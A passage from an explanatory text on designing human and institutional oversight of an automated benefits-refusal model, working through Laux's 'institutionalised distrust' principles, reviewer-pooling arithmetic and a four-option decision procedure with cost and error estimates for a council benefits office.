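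The conflict is harder to resolve when the rules require judgement. Suppose the office may accept a late application if there was a "good reason" for the delay. It could give the same 20 late applications to all ten clerks. If one clerk accepts 16 and another accepts four, the result depends heavily on which clerk handles the application. Replacing "good reason" with a fixed list would solve that problem, but it would shut out applicants whose reasons nobody had thought of. A better compromise is a list of examples that clerks normally follow, with permission to go beyond it if they write down why. Colleagues can then review those exceptions together and add the good ones to the list. Some inconsistency will remain, but that seems acceptable if it allows clerks to consider unusual cases.

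### Proof before use, and checks by several bodies

Somebody has to decide how much inconsistency or error to accept, and the supplier and the office's managers both have an interest in the answer. Green (2021) proposes moving the main safeguard from the individual overseer to institutions. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show empirical evidence that the proposed human oversight works. It could then adopt the algorithm only if the public reviewed and approved the justification through a democratic process.

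The benefits office could have met the first requirement by running the model alongside its old procedure for three months. Caseworkers would have decided the real applications, while clerks tested their reviews on copies. The council would then have seen the catch rate before buying anything.

Public approval is a weaker protection for people who claim benefits, because they are a minority of voters. To save money, a council might knowingly accept errors that harm them. Approval also happens once, while models, staff and caseloads keep changing.

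The legal scholar Johann Laux proposes "institutionalised distrust", which spreads the checks over several bodies and over time. The idea comes from democratic theory. Elections, courts and the separation of powers all assume that officials may be incompetent or self-interested, and people can trust a government more because it has them. Laux applies the same assumption both to the people who oversee an AI system and to those who check the overseers. His six principles could look like this in the benefits office:

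| Principle | In the benefits office | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Justification | The council sees the clerks' test results before it approves the model | Written reasons can suggest more certainty about fairness than anyone has |
| Periodic mandates | The outside auditor changes every three years | Each new auditor has to learn the system |
| Collective decisions | Three people decide disputed appeals | More staff time, and groups can amplify a shared error |
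| Limited powers | The office runs the model, an auditor tests it and a separate body hears appeals | Each body may assume that another has noticed a problem |
| Justiciability and accountability | Applicants can take bad oversight to court | It helps only those who complain |
| Transparency | The office publishes its catch rates and the monitor's role | Figures are useless if lay people can't understand them |

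Laux notes that two people are usually too few to gain accuracy by pooling their judgements. Suppose each reviewer overturns 80% of wrong refusals and 10% of correct ones, and their mistakes are independent. If two reviewers must agree, they overturn 64% of the wrong refusals and 1% of the correct ones. If either can overturn a refusal alone, the figures are 96% and 19%. Compared with a single reviewer, each rule reduces one kind of error but increases the other. A majority of three reduces both, overturning about 90% of the wrong refusals and 3% of the correct ones. Real reviewers read the same file and will share some mistakes, so the gain would be smaller. Using three reviewers also triples the staff time, which the office could manage for difficult appeals but not for 1,000 refusals.

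### A decision procedure

When two demands conflict, an organisation can try four options in order:

1. Redesign the arrangement so that it meets both demands.
2. Narrow the use of the system to cases where it can meet both.
3. Find another lawful basis for the arrangement and add safeguards for the people who lose something.
4. Do not deploy the system.

The first or third option often resolves smaller conflicts. For example, storing codes instead of clerks' names eases the conflict between keeping logs and protecting privacy, and a court can inspect a trade secret that the supplier won't show an applicant.

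Some limits always apply. For example, if most of the 15 entitled people the monitor misses each month share one nationality, having fewer errors overall doesn't excuse the discrimination.

Redesigning the review process resolves much of the conflict in the benefits office. Half of the refusals rest on a single fact. Spending one minute on each of these and ten minutes on each of the others takes about 92 hours a month, and means that a person considers every file. If these reviews catch 80% of the errors, 30 wrong refusals remain, fewer than with the monitor.

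The clerks would also overturn about 85 correct refusals, assuming they still get 10% of those wrong. To reduce these errors, a second clerk could spend ten minutes on each overturned refusal that the monitor didn't flag, while the office pays the others without a second review. The second reviews would cover about 92 files a month and add 15 hours of work. If the second clerk is as accurate as the first and their mistakes are independent, about 32 wrong refusals and 13 wrong awards would remain.

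This comes to 107 hours a month, 74 more than the office has now. The extra hours amount to roughly half a full-time job. Accuracy and dignity seemed to conflict mainly because the budget doesn't cover enough hours for both. A council can decline to pay for more, but it should do so openly, knowing what the money would have bought.

If the council does decline, the office can narrow the model's use. Suppose self-employed people account for 60 of the 1,000 proposed refusals and 40 of the 150 wrong ones. Caseworkers could decide those 60 applications from scratch in half an hour each, or 30 hours a month. Two-minute reviews of the other 940 would leave about 66 wrong refusals, plus any mistakes the caseworkers made. This is a clear improvement for 28 extra hours, but it leaves open whether a two-minute review is real consideration. Deciding all 500 complicated files without the model would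 take 250 hours, much more than it would take to review the model's proposals properly.

The third option is to use the monitor under a statute that authorises automated refusals. Consent would be a poor alternative to a statute, since someone who needs money for food can't freely say no. The letter should tell people that no human has considered their case and let them ask for a human decision by ticking a box. Those who ask should get provisional payments while they wait. If a third of the 814 people asked, ten-minute reviews would take another 45 hours, bringing the total to 76 hours. People who care about a human decision could have one, and the office would keep most of the gain in accuracy. But the applicants who most need help may be the least likely to tick the box, so the office should keep checking a random sample of the rest.

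With no extra money and no statute, the office is left with two-minute reviews and 90 wrong refusals a month. If caseworkers would wrongly refuse only 70 without the model, the city should stop using it for refusals. But if applicants then had to wait four months for a decision, the delay could do more harm than the 20 wrong refusals avoided each month, and the city would need to add staff or pay provisional support.

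On these figures, the city should pay for the 74 hours. Other facts would lead to a different answer:

| If it turned out that... | The office should... |
|---|---|
| The council refuses the money and a statute permits automated refusals | Use the monitor and offer a human decision on request |
| The monitor's hit rate then falls to 50% | Suspend that arrangement, since 90 wrong refusals would remain before any requests |
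| Ten-minute reviews catch hardly more errors than two-minute ones | Spend the extra hours on phoning employers and applicants instead of rereading files |
| The model's errors are concentrated in one group | Give that group's applications to caseworkers |
| Caseworkers without the model made only 20 wrong refusals a month, without long delays | Stop using the model for refusals, even if the council would fund the reviews |
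| Applicants need an answer within hours, as with emergency food support | Pay first and review afterwards |
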